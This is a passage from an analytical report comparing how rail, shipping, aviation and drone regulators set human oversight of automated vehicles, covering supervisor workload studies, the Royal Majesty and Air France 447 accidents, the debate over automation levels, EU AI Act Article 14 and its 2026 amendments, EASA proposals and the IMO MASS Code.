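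### One person, several vehicles

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also seems to depend on the type of vehicle. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people, some ships' navigators and some video gamers, to supervise simulated vessels and intervene when something went wrong. They performed worse with three vessels than with one, and worse when they had 20 seconds to intervene rather than 60. Half an hour of passive monitoring bored them more than five minutes did, but made little difference to their performance.

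The result for drones was very different. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from the delivery company Wing on the company's own simulator. Each pilot first supervised about 30 drones in flight and later roughly 60 to 90. The researchers estimated workload from sensor measurements such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes. A computer model prepared for the study had predicted overload for both.

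Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance. That claim is too strong for a study of six people, run jointly with a company that benefits from high ratios. A difference that is not statistically significant in so small a group could still be real.

The weather test is also less reassuring than the workload figures. Partway through the last task, the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilots should have paused deliveries. They knew roughly when an update was due, but often took some time to notice it. A few still had not paused the system more than five minutes later, even though a drone can land in 30 seconds.

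The ship and drone experiments probably produced different results because their participants had different jobs. Wing's drones respond to many problems by themselves, so the pilots mostly watched the airspace and the weather, while the people supervising ships had to take control. If so, the number of vehicles one person can safely supervise depends on what the software can do, and a supervisor might be able to handle more future ships than present-day drones.

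Automating all the routine work does not remove the limit on how much one person can supervise. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the engineering and operation of safety-critical systems, cites American military trials in which one person supervised 100 air and ground robots. The person managed, but their measured workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold.

People can also perform worse when they have too few vehicles to monitor. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and decided which ones needed help from a separate remote operator. They did best with five to seven cars. With only three, they tended to interfere when nothing was wrong.

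The number of vehicles per operator matters most when one vehicle takes up all of the operator's attention. Naumann and Adam (2025) discuss a remote operator who monitors several automated trains and drives one by tablet after a malfunction, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. The operator can hardly watch the other trains during that time, but if one of them develops a fault, it can stop and wait for the operator. An aircraft cannot wait in the same way, so a ratio that is safe for trains could be dangerous for aircraft even if the operators were equally busy. Ryan reports in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that NASA and Wisk, a company developing self-flying air taxis, have simulated one ground operator with three aircraft.

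### Two accidents under continuous supervision

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people. Within an hour or so, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The system switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot followed that estimate. The officers kept watch throughout but did not realise the estimate was drifting. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

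Nobody died, and for most of the voyage a small change of course would have prevented the grounding. The inequality did not hold because the officers took more than a day to notice. Lack of feedback from the equipment was the main factor, according to an analysis cited by Papadimitriou and colleagues, so a clear warning would have helped the officers far more than extra time.

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had far less time. In June 2009, as their Airbus A330 crossed the Atlantic, ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three pilots recognised the stall in time to recover, despite repeated warnings. The aircraft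 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

Both vehicles had people on duty who were supposed to be watching, so neither had crossed the shared threshold, but the remedies would have been different. On the Royal Majesty, a routine check against a second source of position, even once an hour, would have been enough. On flight 447, the crew had to understand an unfamiliar failure within a minute or two, which calls for different training and displays.

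Railways may develop similar problems. A desk study for Sweden in the Europe's Rail report on human factors found that drivers who move from driving to supervising become more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. The study analysed how drivers' tasks would change but did not measure drivers at work, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

### Surroundings, bystanders and captains

Supporters of separate thresholds can also point to differences that have little to do with reaction times.

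One reason for separate thresholds is that the sectors differ in how much can go wrong around the vehicle. A metro operator can keep most unexpected obstacles off its track, but a shipowner has no control over kayaks in a harbour. Airliners mostly fly where controllers keep aircraft apart, while small drones share low airspace with helicopters and birds.

The sectors also differ in who gets hurt. A small drone has no passengers, so the main danger is to people below. Hoem and colleagues report an EASA estimate that a falling 250-gram drone has a 1% chance of killing a person it hits, and a 600-gram drone has a 50% chance. They also cite a 2013 study of large American drones, which had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about one for crewed aircraft. A regulator might accept a high rate of lost drones over farmland but could never accept the same rate for airliners.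 For a very light drone over an empty field, it may not matter much whether the inequality holds.

This argument supports varying the rules with the danger, but not necessarily with the sector. The two falling drones belong to the same sector, but the heavier one is 50 times as likely to kill the person it hits.

The sectors also differ in whether one person is in command. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a master, and international aviation rules give the pilot in command the final say over the aircraft. Railways have no real equivalent, because a driver obeys signals that somebody else controls.

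A shared law would have to accommodate these offices unless most of the world's governments agreed to change them. That is a serious practical obstacle, but it has little bearing on safety, because a master ashore still holds the office even with too many ships to watch.

### One rule with the numbers left blank

Defenders of a shared threshold can reasonably reply that the inequality is itself a single rule for every vehicle, and that braking distances, reaction times and fleet sizes are only inputs to it. One law for all four sectors could require every operator to show that the inequality holds, and each sector's regulator could supply the numbers.

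This deals with most of the evidence above. It would also improve the shared threshold, which relies on a watching driver even at 160 km/h, when the driver may be unable to stop in time. The law would avoid that mistake if it tested the whole inequality instead of only whether the driver is watching.

The reply works less well for airliners. When one pilot sleeps during cruise, the other is still watching, so the flight has not crossed the shared threshold. Yet the EASA-commissioned study concluded that nobody can show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty, partly because a lone pilot may fall ill or make a mistake that goes unnoticed. No choice of reaction time would account for that risk, because the inequality is based on the assumption that a fit and competent person is there to react.

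A defender could add another blank, for the number of people who must be on duty, and put "two" in it for airliners. They could add one more for what counts as a fallback state. But each new blank leaves more of the decision to the sectors. Filled in, the rule might look like this:

| Sector | Where the duty might change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | When nobody on board watches the track, between GoA2 and GoA3 | Equipment or barriers must then deal with every obstacle |
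| Shipping | When the last officer leaves the bridge | Somebody has to get back and understand the situation before the ship reaches danger |
| Airliners | When fewer than two pilots are awake and on duty | One pilot may fall ill or make an unnoticed mistake, and the aircraft cannot stop |
| Drones | When one person oversees more drones than tests have shown to be safe | Several drones may need help at the same moment |

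No regulator has proposed this set of thresholds, and each one is open to argument. Three of the four are close to the shared threshold because they mark the point where continuous watching ends or stops being realistic. Only the airliner threshold comes clearly earlier. The case for separate thresholds is therefore strong for airliners but weaker for the other three sectors, where it mainly shows that regulators need different numbers.

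Separate thresholds would also have drawbacks. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most research on transport automation stays within one sector, and separate laws would give regulators even less reason to learn from each other. They would also create disputes about where one sector ends and another begins. A passenger aircraft with no pilot on board could count as an airliner or as a very large drone, and the two thresholds above would treat it differently.

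A more basic difficulty is that a sector is a poor guide to how much time a person has to intervene. A driver has far more time in a train moving slowly through a yard than in an express, and a ship's crew has far more warning in mid-ocean than in a harbour. A single threshold for shipping would either keep officers on the bridge unnecessarily in mid-ocean or be dangerously lax in a harbour.

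## The case for regulating functions and risk instead of levels

A single threshold would not suit even one ship, because there is far more time to react in mid-ocean than in a harbour. Some engineers and regulators conclude that the law should stop grading whole vehicles in any sector. They would instead set the oversight for each function according to how much harm its failure could do.

### The Defense Science Board's objections

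The Defense Science Board made this argument in its 2012 report on military autonomy. It had reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the US defence department had funded, and it called them "counter-productive", saying they drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator worked together.

The Board thought that planners had misread Sheridan. He had offered his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer were sharing the work at a given moment, but planners treated them as a roadmap of increasingly difficult milestones. Developers then concentrated on the functions needed to reach the next milestone and neglected less visible ones, such as displays that let operators check whether an aircraft was still pursuing the right goal. Extra staff had to compensate for these omissions.

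The Board proposed replacing levels with three ways of examining each design. Designers would first consider everyone who uses the automation, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission. They would then go through the mission phase by phase, because the division of work that is best during take-off may be poor during a search. Finally, they would weigh five trade-offs, such as doing the expected job efficiently versus coping with surprises, or following a plan versus noticing that it no longer works.

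Drone patrols illustrated the trade-off between efficiency and coping with surprises. The military had expected to keep about 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and the patrols' task broadened. It became common for 170 people to support a single patrol of unmanned aircraft.

Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented the Board's framework to industry as background to the defence department's research plans. The Board was advising people who design and buy military equipment, and its framework can help them find a bad design. But a railway can't use it to decide whether somebody has to be on duty on a given night.

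### Do levels predict how well people perform?

Regulators would have good reason to keep levels if a vehicle's level predicted how well people could oversee it. Researchers debated whether it does in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with the engineer David Kaber's qualified defence of levels.

Much of the argument was about the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation is supposed to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their analysis of 18 earlier studies, in which they found this pattern. If the pattern held everywhere, a regulator could treat a high level of automation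 as a sign that the human backup was likely to be weak.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. When they looked at those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, most of the correlations between automation and performance were zero. They suspected that the concept of automation levels was itself faulty, and doubted that more data or finer levels would fix it.

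Kaber accepted that the experimental results were inconsistent. He wanted more detailed levels, each with a description of its likely effects on workload, awareness and performance. He was reluctant to discard the existing levels before designers had something better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory that doesn't predict much.

The other contributors were divided:

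- Sheridan, whose ten levels started the field, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.
- Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, as Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarised her view.
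- Miller objected that levels cut a continuous range into blocks and lose detail. Even an email filter does several things that one level misdescribes.
- Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended levels, and argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.
- Endsley also kept levels, but as one factor in a larger model that includes the design of the operator's displays.

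In a follow-up study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning had expert crews use a computerised assistant at several degrees of automation in a full nuclear plant simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and one measure of their awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the assistant kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work.

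That seems right, and it is awkward for a regulator. A high automation level may be a reasonable cue to examine the human backup more closely, but it is no substitute for testing that backup with the people who will do the job.

### What one number for a vehicle leaves out

Even if levels predicted human performance well, each would have to be assigned to a specific function, because a vehicle usually runs several functions at different levels at once. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group on airliner automation, which found that several airlines had trained pilots with a strict hierarchy of levels and then given it up. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. Oil drilling engineers also discussed levels, over five or six meetings, and when a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone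 found the idea useful, nobody did.

The level of automation can also change during a trip. Some US fighters have a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A pilot may fly by hand for an hour, have the computer take over for a few seconds and then get control back. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that the system is credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

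Two vehicles with the same range of automation levels can need quite different training and alerts, depending on whether the operator or the system changes the level. An operator who chooses when to hand over a task can prepare for it, but may be too busy to choose at all. If the system chooses, the change may take the operator by surprise.

The fighter system also shows that more automation isn't always riskier, since its computer can overrule the pilot to prevent a crash. But more automation isn't always better either. According to an article in Technology and Society, the road scale encourages innovators to pursue more automation without any judgement of whether the result is desirable.

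Defenders of levels have a good answer to the first two objections. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats what to automate, how far to automate it and when as separate choices. Levels used this way can differ between functions and change over time. The objections then apply only to giving a whole vehicle one fixed level, as most laws based on levels would do.

### Rating conditions and readiness separately

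Another objection is that a level means little without the conditions a system is designed for. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) therefore proposes rating the SAE level, the operational design domain (ODD) and technical readiness separately.

They describe the ODD with a short code covering the country, other road users, type of road, weather and light, speed, and any special requirements. Readiness runs from 1 to 9, adapted from a NASA scale. A system at 6 has been on the road with a safety driver, one at 8 has approval, and one at 9 is in commercial use. Here are their four main examples in words:

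| System | Level | Conditions | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck between depots | 4 | US highways, day or night, rain but no ice, up to 130 km/h | 6 |
| Parking system in a garage closed to people | 4 | Automated traffic only, up to 7 km/h | Not rated |
| Mercedes-Benz highway pilot | 3 | German and US highways, dry daylight, up to 60 km/h, with a vehicle ahead | 9 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | San Francisco, day or night, rain but no ice, up to 60 km/h | 9 |

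Three of the four are at level 4 but have very little else in common. The same ratings would help tell GoA4 trains apart. For example, the camera-guided train that Hunter and colleagues studied for Berlin would have a readiness of only about 2, because it is still a concept.

Betz and colleagues criticise the SAE levels but keep them only to record who is responsible for the driving. The levels are well established for that, and the legal framework depends on them. Betz and colleagues also admit that experts might code the same vehicle differently, and that their scheme can't yet distinguish light rain from heavy rain.

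A regulator would need more than these three ratings. The top readiness score means that a company is running the system commercially, which does not guarantee that it runs safely. None of the ratings measures how much harm a failure could cause.

### The procedure

Regulating by function and risk means working through a vehicle in roughly this order:

1. **List the functions.** At sea, ABS's *Autonomy* counts duties that protect life or the environment as well as those that run the vessel. The list should include jobs that staff do without anyone having written them down, such as noticing a strange noise.
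2. **Assign each function to a person or a machine.** The assignment may differ between phases of the trip, and there should be a second one for when the first fails.
3. **State the operating conditions for each function.** Cameras may have narrower limits than brakes do.
4. **Assess the risk.** For each function, the company estimates how likely a failure is in those conditions, how bad it would be, and how long anyone would have to prevent harm.
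5. **Set the oversight.** The regulator decides whether the function needs continuous supervision, on-call supervision, or proof in advance that it can run without either.

No regulator prescribes exactly these steps, but parts of them are already in use. The MASS Code allocates each function to a person or to software, and the EU's drone rules sort flights by risk. ALFUS scored missions and surroundings separately from independence. *AROS Class Notations*, from the certification society DNV, covers navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions separately. Each function is assigned one of four control modes, from remote control to full autonomy, and one of three locations for whoever is in control.

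### An unattended train, function by function

Imagine a GoA4 train on an urban line above ground. The line has fences but no platform doors, and one controller looks after ten trains. The procedure might produce the following table for five of the train's functions:

| Function | Who does it | Conditions | Worst likely result of failure | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | Signalling | The whole line | A collision with many deaths | Strict proof in advance |
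| Watching the track | Cameras and software | Up to 80 km/h in clear weather, slower in fog | The train hits a person | Proof in advance; a controller lowers the speed limit in fog |
| Closing the doors | Door sensors | Normal crowding | A passenger is trapped | Controller on call; platform staff on busy days |
| Responding to smoke | The controller, after an alarm | Whenever passengers are on board | Passengers cannot get out in time | On call, with a limit on how long an alarm can wait |
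| Moving the train after a breakdown | A remote driver | Walking pace, with a working video link | The train hits a person or another train | Continuous, with one driver for one train |

The speed limit in fog comes from the braking formula. If fog prevents the cameras from recognising a person more than 100 metres away and the train brakes at 1.0 m/s², the highest safe speed is the square root of 2 × 1.0 × 100, which is about 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. The real limit would be a little lower, because the software needs time to react.

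All five rows are graded GoA4. A law requiring someone to be on call at GoA4 would suit the doors and the smoke alarm. It would do almost nothing for a person on the track, because a controller in charge of ten trains could not react in time. It would be much too weak for the broken-down train, because the person driving it by video must not look away.

If the operator then installs platform doors and replaces the fences with walls, watching the track becomes far less critical. The regulator could reasonably relax the camera requirements, even though the train is still GoA4.

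An engineer who assesses the table one row at a time could miss failures that affect more than one function. For example, the same cameras may serve both the obstacle detector and the remote driver, so fog or a power fault could disable both at once.

Some critics of levels would also dislike this procedure. In Kaber's summary of the 2018 debate, Lee warns against treating automation as a single independent element, and Johnson and colleagues want designers to study how people and machines depend on each other. Jamieson and Skraaning trace doubts about dividing work into human and machine functions back to 1963. The risk assessment has to cover connections between functions, which makes it longer and harder.

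### What case-by-case approval costs

Shipping has the most relevant experience of the drawbacks of case-by-case approval. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, most of them engineers at DNV, write that early autonomous ship projects each relied on a separate qualification process, which led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety required and "considerable engineering overhead". They had a reason to stress the problem, since they were introducing DNV's own scheme as a remedy, but their account is plausible because each new design meant arguing again about what counted as good enough.

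The MASS Code should reduce this work but not end it. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis expects the Code to provide a baseline for more standardised approvals, but also expects flag states and certification societies to keep assessing projects case by case.

Results are also hard to compare. Under DNV's scheme, four modes and three locations give 12 combinations for each function. A ship with all four functions could in principle be described in 12⁴, or 20,736, ways. Many would make no practical sense, but even a few hundred would be too many for a port inspector to remember, whereas the five railway grades are easy to learn.

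Regulators also differ in expertise. A large aviation authority can employ machine learning specialists, while a small flag state may have none and depend on a certification society, which the shipowner normally pays. Companies might then register ships wherever approval is easiest. Levels can be abused too, but an outsider can more easily notice that a train has no attendant than find a weak assumption in a 300-page risk assessment.

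Finally, the public would lose a simple label, and few passengers would read a table like the one above before boarding. The size of that loss is debatable, because simple labels often mislead. Kasimatis calls the *Yara Birkeland* the world's first fully electric, autonomous, zero-emission container ship, but notes in the same sentence that it has operated under human supervision since 2022.

### What levels can still do

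According to the National Academies' summary, Kaber and Endsley defend levels as a way to give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and to help researchers study the effects of automation systematically. They add that levels can change over time, and that designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they use the word "level". These arguments are about design and research, but a definite meaning matters for law too. A company needs to know which rules will apply before it spends years building a vehicle, and it can't learn that in advance from a risk assessment.

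Levels could therefore serve as triggers. A company whose system reached a certain level would have to carry out the full assessment, which would determine the details. Cummings complains that levels are useful only for classification, but classification is all this use requires. Railways already do something similar, since the IEC's standard for trains without drivers or staff calls for a risk analysis to choose the safeguards.

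A trigger for human oversight can be something other than an automation level. The EU's open category for drones depends mainly on weight, height and distance from people, which an operator can check without understanding software. Those limits work because they track how much harm a small drone can do. They would be less useful for a metro, which carries the same number of passengers with or without a person watching the track.

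The shared threshold, the end of continuous watching, could also trigger a full assessment of one safety function at a time. The lookout function on an ore carrier would then need a full assessment for mid-ocean but not for the harbour. Taken literally, the rule would also cover ordinary railway signalling, which has kept trains apart for decades without anyone watching every circuit, so the law would have to accept existing approvals for proven equipment.

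## What regulators have harmonised and what they have not

No regulator has adopted a common threshold for human oversight of trains, ships, aircraft and drones, or a common procedure for setting oversight for each function. Harmonisation takes three forms. Countries can agree on rules for a single sector, as the IMO's members do for ships. A legal system can apply one rule to several sectors, as the EU attempted with its AI Act. Regulators and engineers can also adopt the same terms and methods without changing anyone's duties. Agreements between countries on single sectors have progressed the most, and laws that span several sectors have progressed the least.

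### Who can bind whom

| Sector | Who makes common rules | Whom the rules bind |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | The IMO's members, through treaties such as SOLAS | States that have joined the treaty, which enforce it on ships under their flags |
| Aviation worldwide | ICAO | Its member states, which must report where their own rules differ |
| Aviation in the EU | The European Commission, usually on EASA's proposals | Manufacturers, airlines and drone operators in the member states |
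| Main-line rail in the EU | The European Commission, on drafts from the EU Agency for Railways | Railways and manufacturers in the member states |
| Rail worldwide | Nobody, though the IEC publishes standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard |

Ships and airliners cross borders, so governments agreed in the 1940s to set up permanent international bodies for them. Most trains stay on one network, and metro trains stay within one city. Most of the trains that already run at GoA4 are metros, which the EU's directive on rail interoperability excludes, so they follow national or local rules.

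The IMO has treaty powers but has chosen not to make the MASS Code binding before 2032. For now, it only "invites" governments to give effect to the Code, and asks them to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable".

A rule for all four sectors needs a lawmaker with authority over all of them, and no international organisation has that authority. A parliament does, but treaties limit what it can change. The EU, for instance, could hardly abolish the role of ship's master or pilot in command. Each sector also has its own regulator, with its own engineers and standards of evidence. Countries that negotiate a rule for ships alone at least start from the same treaty and the same kind of vehicle.

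### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, is the best test of whether one rule can cover several sectors. It sets common requirements for "high-risk" AI in many industries, from medical devices to lifts. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Companies must design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who have that job must be able to:

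- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it does
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The developer can build the means of oversight into the system, or specify measures for the company that uses it, or both.

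Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but sets no automation level at which a duty begins. This is much closer to regulating by function and risk than to setting a threshold. The Act specifies a number of people only for AI systems that identify somebody remotely from biometric data such as a face, where two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

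Article 14 also does not settle whether a person has to watch the whole time. Suppose an AI system watches the track for a GoA4 train, and one controller looks after ten such trains. The controller could not override the system in the seconds before a collision. The manufacturer could cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" and argue that the controller still oversees the system by checking its performance, lowering the speed limit in fog and taking a faulty train out of service. A regulator could cite the word "effectively" and reply that oversight is not effective if nobody can prevent the collision. A system that nobody could stop or override would probably not satisfy either wording.

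### Why the rule stops short of most transport

Article 14 does not apply directly to most vehicles. The Act divides product laws into two groups, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists as amended. High-risk AI in products under Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B lists the laws on main-line rail, marine equipment, aviation and road vehicles, where each sector's own rules still govern.

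Article 2(2) creates this division. The European Union rewrote it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only three parts of the Act now apply in full: the definition of high-risk AI in products, a new article on testing, and the closing articles, most of which amend other laws. The closing articles, which have applied since 27 July 2026, require the Commission to take the Act's requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when it writes new sector rules for AI safety components.

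| Product | What happens to the Act's requirements | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Main-line trains | The Commission takes them into account in new interoperability rules | None |
| Marine equipment | The Commission takes them into account in technical specifications and testing standards | None |
| Aircraft and drones | The Commission takes them into account in new aviation rules | None |
| Machinery | The Commission must add requirements that reflect them | 2 August 2028 |
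| Pleasure boats and cableways | They apply directly to high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 |

The transport duty is weak compared with the duty in the machinery row. The July amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but they also required the Commission to write matching requirements by a fixed date and keep a consistent level of protection. For trains, ships and aircraft, the Commission could consider Article 14, decide that existing rules were good enough, and change nothing. This is partly reasonable because aviation and rail already had demanding approval systems. Under the amendments, the aviation duty should not interfere with existing governance or certification.

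The division also produces some odd boundaries. Article 14 can apply directly to AI that steers a private yacht, but not to AI that steers a container ship. The entry for the main aviation law covers only the design and sale of unmanned aircraft and their equipment, so on a literal reading AI in an airliner is not high-risk under this part of the Act. Aviation rulemakers still have to take the requirements into account for airliners, because a separate article amends the aviation law. Metros are probably not covered at all, since the rail directive excludes them.

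The Act now applies more directly to testing in all the Section B sectors. Under the new Article 60a, a member state may let companies test high-risk AI for these products in real conditions, to check it against requirements that include Article 14. The company must agree a testing plan with the authorities, and suitably qualified people must oversee the tests. This is probably the closest thing in EU law to a common oversight rule for trains, marine equipment and drones, although it covers only tests in member states that choose to allow them.

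The July amendments also delayed the requirements for high-risk AI in products by a year, to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Transport regulators will therefore have to wait to see how Article 14 works in practice in other industries.

### Aviation's two proposals

Aviation appears to be furthest along of the Section B transport sectors. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the chapter of the Act that includes Article 14. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers AI that learns from data, at EASA's levels 1 and 2, and includes guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA plans to extend it to other techniques,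 including generative AI.

The specifications are generic. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build them into the regulations for each part of aviation. That step matters more for legal duties, because EASA can issue technical specifications itself but only the Commission can change the regulations that bind airlines and manufacturers.

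The consultation on the first proposal ran for three months, and in September 2026 it was still a proposal. EASA does not appear to have published the second by early December. It was not among the entries up to late April on EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, and EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference describes the first proposal without mentioning a second.

EASA may also have more to cover than it expected. The July amendments extended the duty to take the Act into account to seven more articles of the main aviation law, on matters such as crew training, air operations and aerodromes. The European Union calls this a "technical correction", but it is a fairly large change. The earlier list mainly concerned aircraft, air traffic management and drones, while the additions include air operations, where the rules determine how many pilots an airline needs.

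EASA has adapted the Act's idea of oversight to suit aircraft. Article 14 refers to a stop button or a similar procedure, while EASA asks for a workable human role that includes training, alerts, override and recovery. Recovery makes more sense than stopping for an aircraft that cannot stop in the air. EASA also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong. This is a better test than a list of abilities because it also covers whether the person has time to use them.

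Pilots' representatives want a stricter rule than EASA's. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association's view that "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or trace, are unsuitable for safety-related uses. Taken literally, that could exclude many neural networks, including some that perform very well in tests. EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the situation, which is more workable but leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever approves the system.

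NPA 2025-07, the most advanced attempt to bring Article 14 into transport, also does not yet cover level 3, the hardest case. EASA has only draft guidance for that level.

### Rail and marine equipment

For rail, the European Commission's *Article 106* adds the duty to the directive on interoperability. The duty applies when the Commission sets objectives for the technical specifications or adopts them, so the current specifications do not have to change until their next revision. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any rail rules on AI under this duty, which is only four months old.

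Article 14 would change little under the present specifications anyway, because they define automatic operation only at GoA2, where a driver still watches the track. Human oversight will become a practical issue for the Commission if it extends the specifications to GoA3 or GoA4.

The European Commission's *Article 105* makes a similar change for marine equipment, such as radars and lifeboats on EU-flagged ships. Here too, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any AI-specific requirements. The directive concerns equipment, so even an ambitious revision would not determine who keeps watch or who is in command.

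Shipping may end up with requirements close to those of Article 14 through the IMO's MASS Code, which has a nearly identical list of what crew and remote operators should be able to do. The Code also has a chapter on software, with headings that would suit a law on AI, such as "transparency and explainability", "accountability" and "unintended bias". It is stricter than Article 14 on one point, that people should always be prepared to take over, and it applies to conventional software as well as AI.

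### One term with several meanings

The operational design domain (ODD) has spread between sectors more successfully than any legal rule. In 2020 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883, a voluntary standard listing the conditions an automated road vehicle's ODD should describe. It sorts them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and moving elements (such as traffic). In 2024 BSI built on it to produce Flex 1904, a voluntary equivalent for new kinds of aircraft such as drones and air taxis.

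WMG, University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* describes a campaign to take the idea further. In 2022, Warwick proposed a common approach to safety on land, in the air and at sea, and the following year it published a paper with 38 organisations. Workshops in Tokyo and Singapore then introduced shipping specialists to operational design domains (ODDs). Developers of rules for automated road vehicles also borrowed from aviation's experience with safety management and with checking that simulators are realistic enough.

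Warwick reports "widespread adoption" of operational design domains (ODDs) in aviation and shipping. The workshops alone are weak evidence for shipping, and in 2024 Warwick was still planning to start work on a standard list of maritime conditions. The MASS Code is much stronger evidence, because governments agreed on a text that defines the term. Warwick's work largely leaves out railways, since it uses "land" to mean roads. The railway grades do not include an ODD, although the Chinese classification for autonomous trains does.

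But the sectors don't use the term in the same way:

| Sector | What an ODD describes | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The conditions for one driving automation system | A person takes over, or the vehicle reaches a fallback state |
| Crewed aviation | The range of conditions for one trained AI component; EASA calls the equivalent for a whole AI system its "operational domain" | Pilots or other equipment continue the flight |
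| Drones | The conditions in which a function has a particular JARUS automation level | The level no longer applies |
| Shipping | The limits of one system or function, including faults it can tolerate | The ship may continue if it is still within its operational envelope |

The IMO has broadened the term ODD the most. Its definition includes internal events such as the failure of a component, whereas the road scale treats failures separately from operating conditions. The design documents for a ship's system should also state how much people take part. Warwick had planned to reconcile the ODD with shipping's operational envelope, and the IMO did so by making each system's ODD part of the ship's envelope.

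These differences could cause trouble for suppliers. Suppose a company sells the same two-camera system to a carmaker and a shipyard, and one camera fails. In the car, this counts as a system failure even on a clear day on an approved road, but the ship's system is still working within its limits if the company included single-camera operation in the ODD. The company could reuse its data on rain and darkness, but an engineer who assumed "within the ODD" meant the same thing in both documents could misjudge how well the equipment was working.

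Still, a shared term with slightly different meanings is more useful than four unrelated ones. Every version requires the company to write down where its system works, which a regulator can then test. Under the MASS Code, a system should also be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, which would be a sensible requirement in any sector.

### What has travelled between sectors

Besides operating limits, four other elements now appear in several sectors.

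The first is the fallback state. The road scale has a minimal risk condition, Article 14 refers to a halt in a safe state, and the MASS Code has fallback states that need not involve stopping. The IMO also expects companies to plan how a ship will enter a fallback state, stay in it safely and recover from it, and to be able to test the plan. Such a plan would also suit a metro, since passengers in a stopped train eventually need to get out.

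Remote centres have also spread, but the rules for them differ more between sectors than the basic arrangement does. Metros have had control centres for decades, and the FAA's proposed drone rules would require coordinators who oversee flights remotely. Shipping has the most detailed rules for the centre itself. A shipowner can have a separate company run the centre, but that company needs a safety management system and certificates similar to those of an ordinary ship operator. If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the flag state should also review the certificates it has issued to the centre for other ships. The drone proposal mostly regulates the operating company and its staff.

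All four sectors have incident reporting, mainly because each developed its own system long before AI. The European Union told the Commission to reflect the AI Act's incident reporting rules in the machinery rules, but did not require the same for rail, marine equipment or aviation. Companies do have to report serious incidents during real-world tests under Article 60a. An AI fault that appeared first on a train and later on a ship could therefore be recorded in two separate databases without anyone connecting the two.

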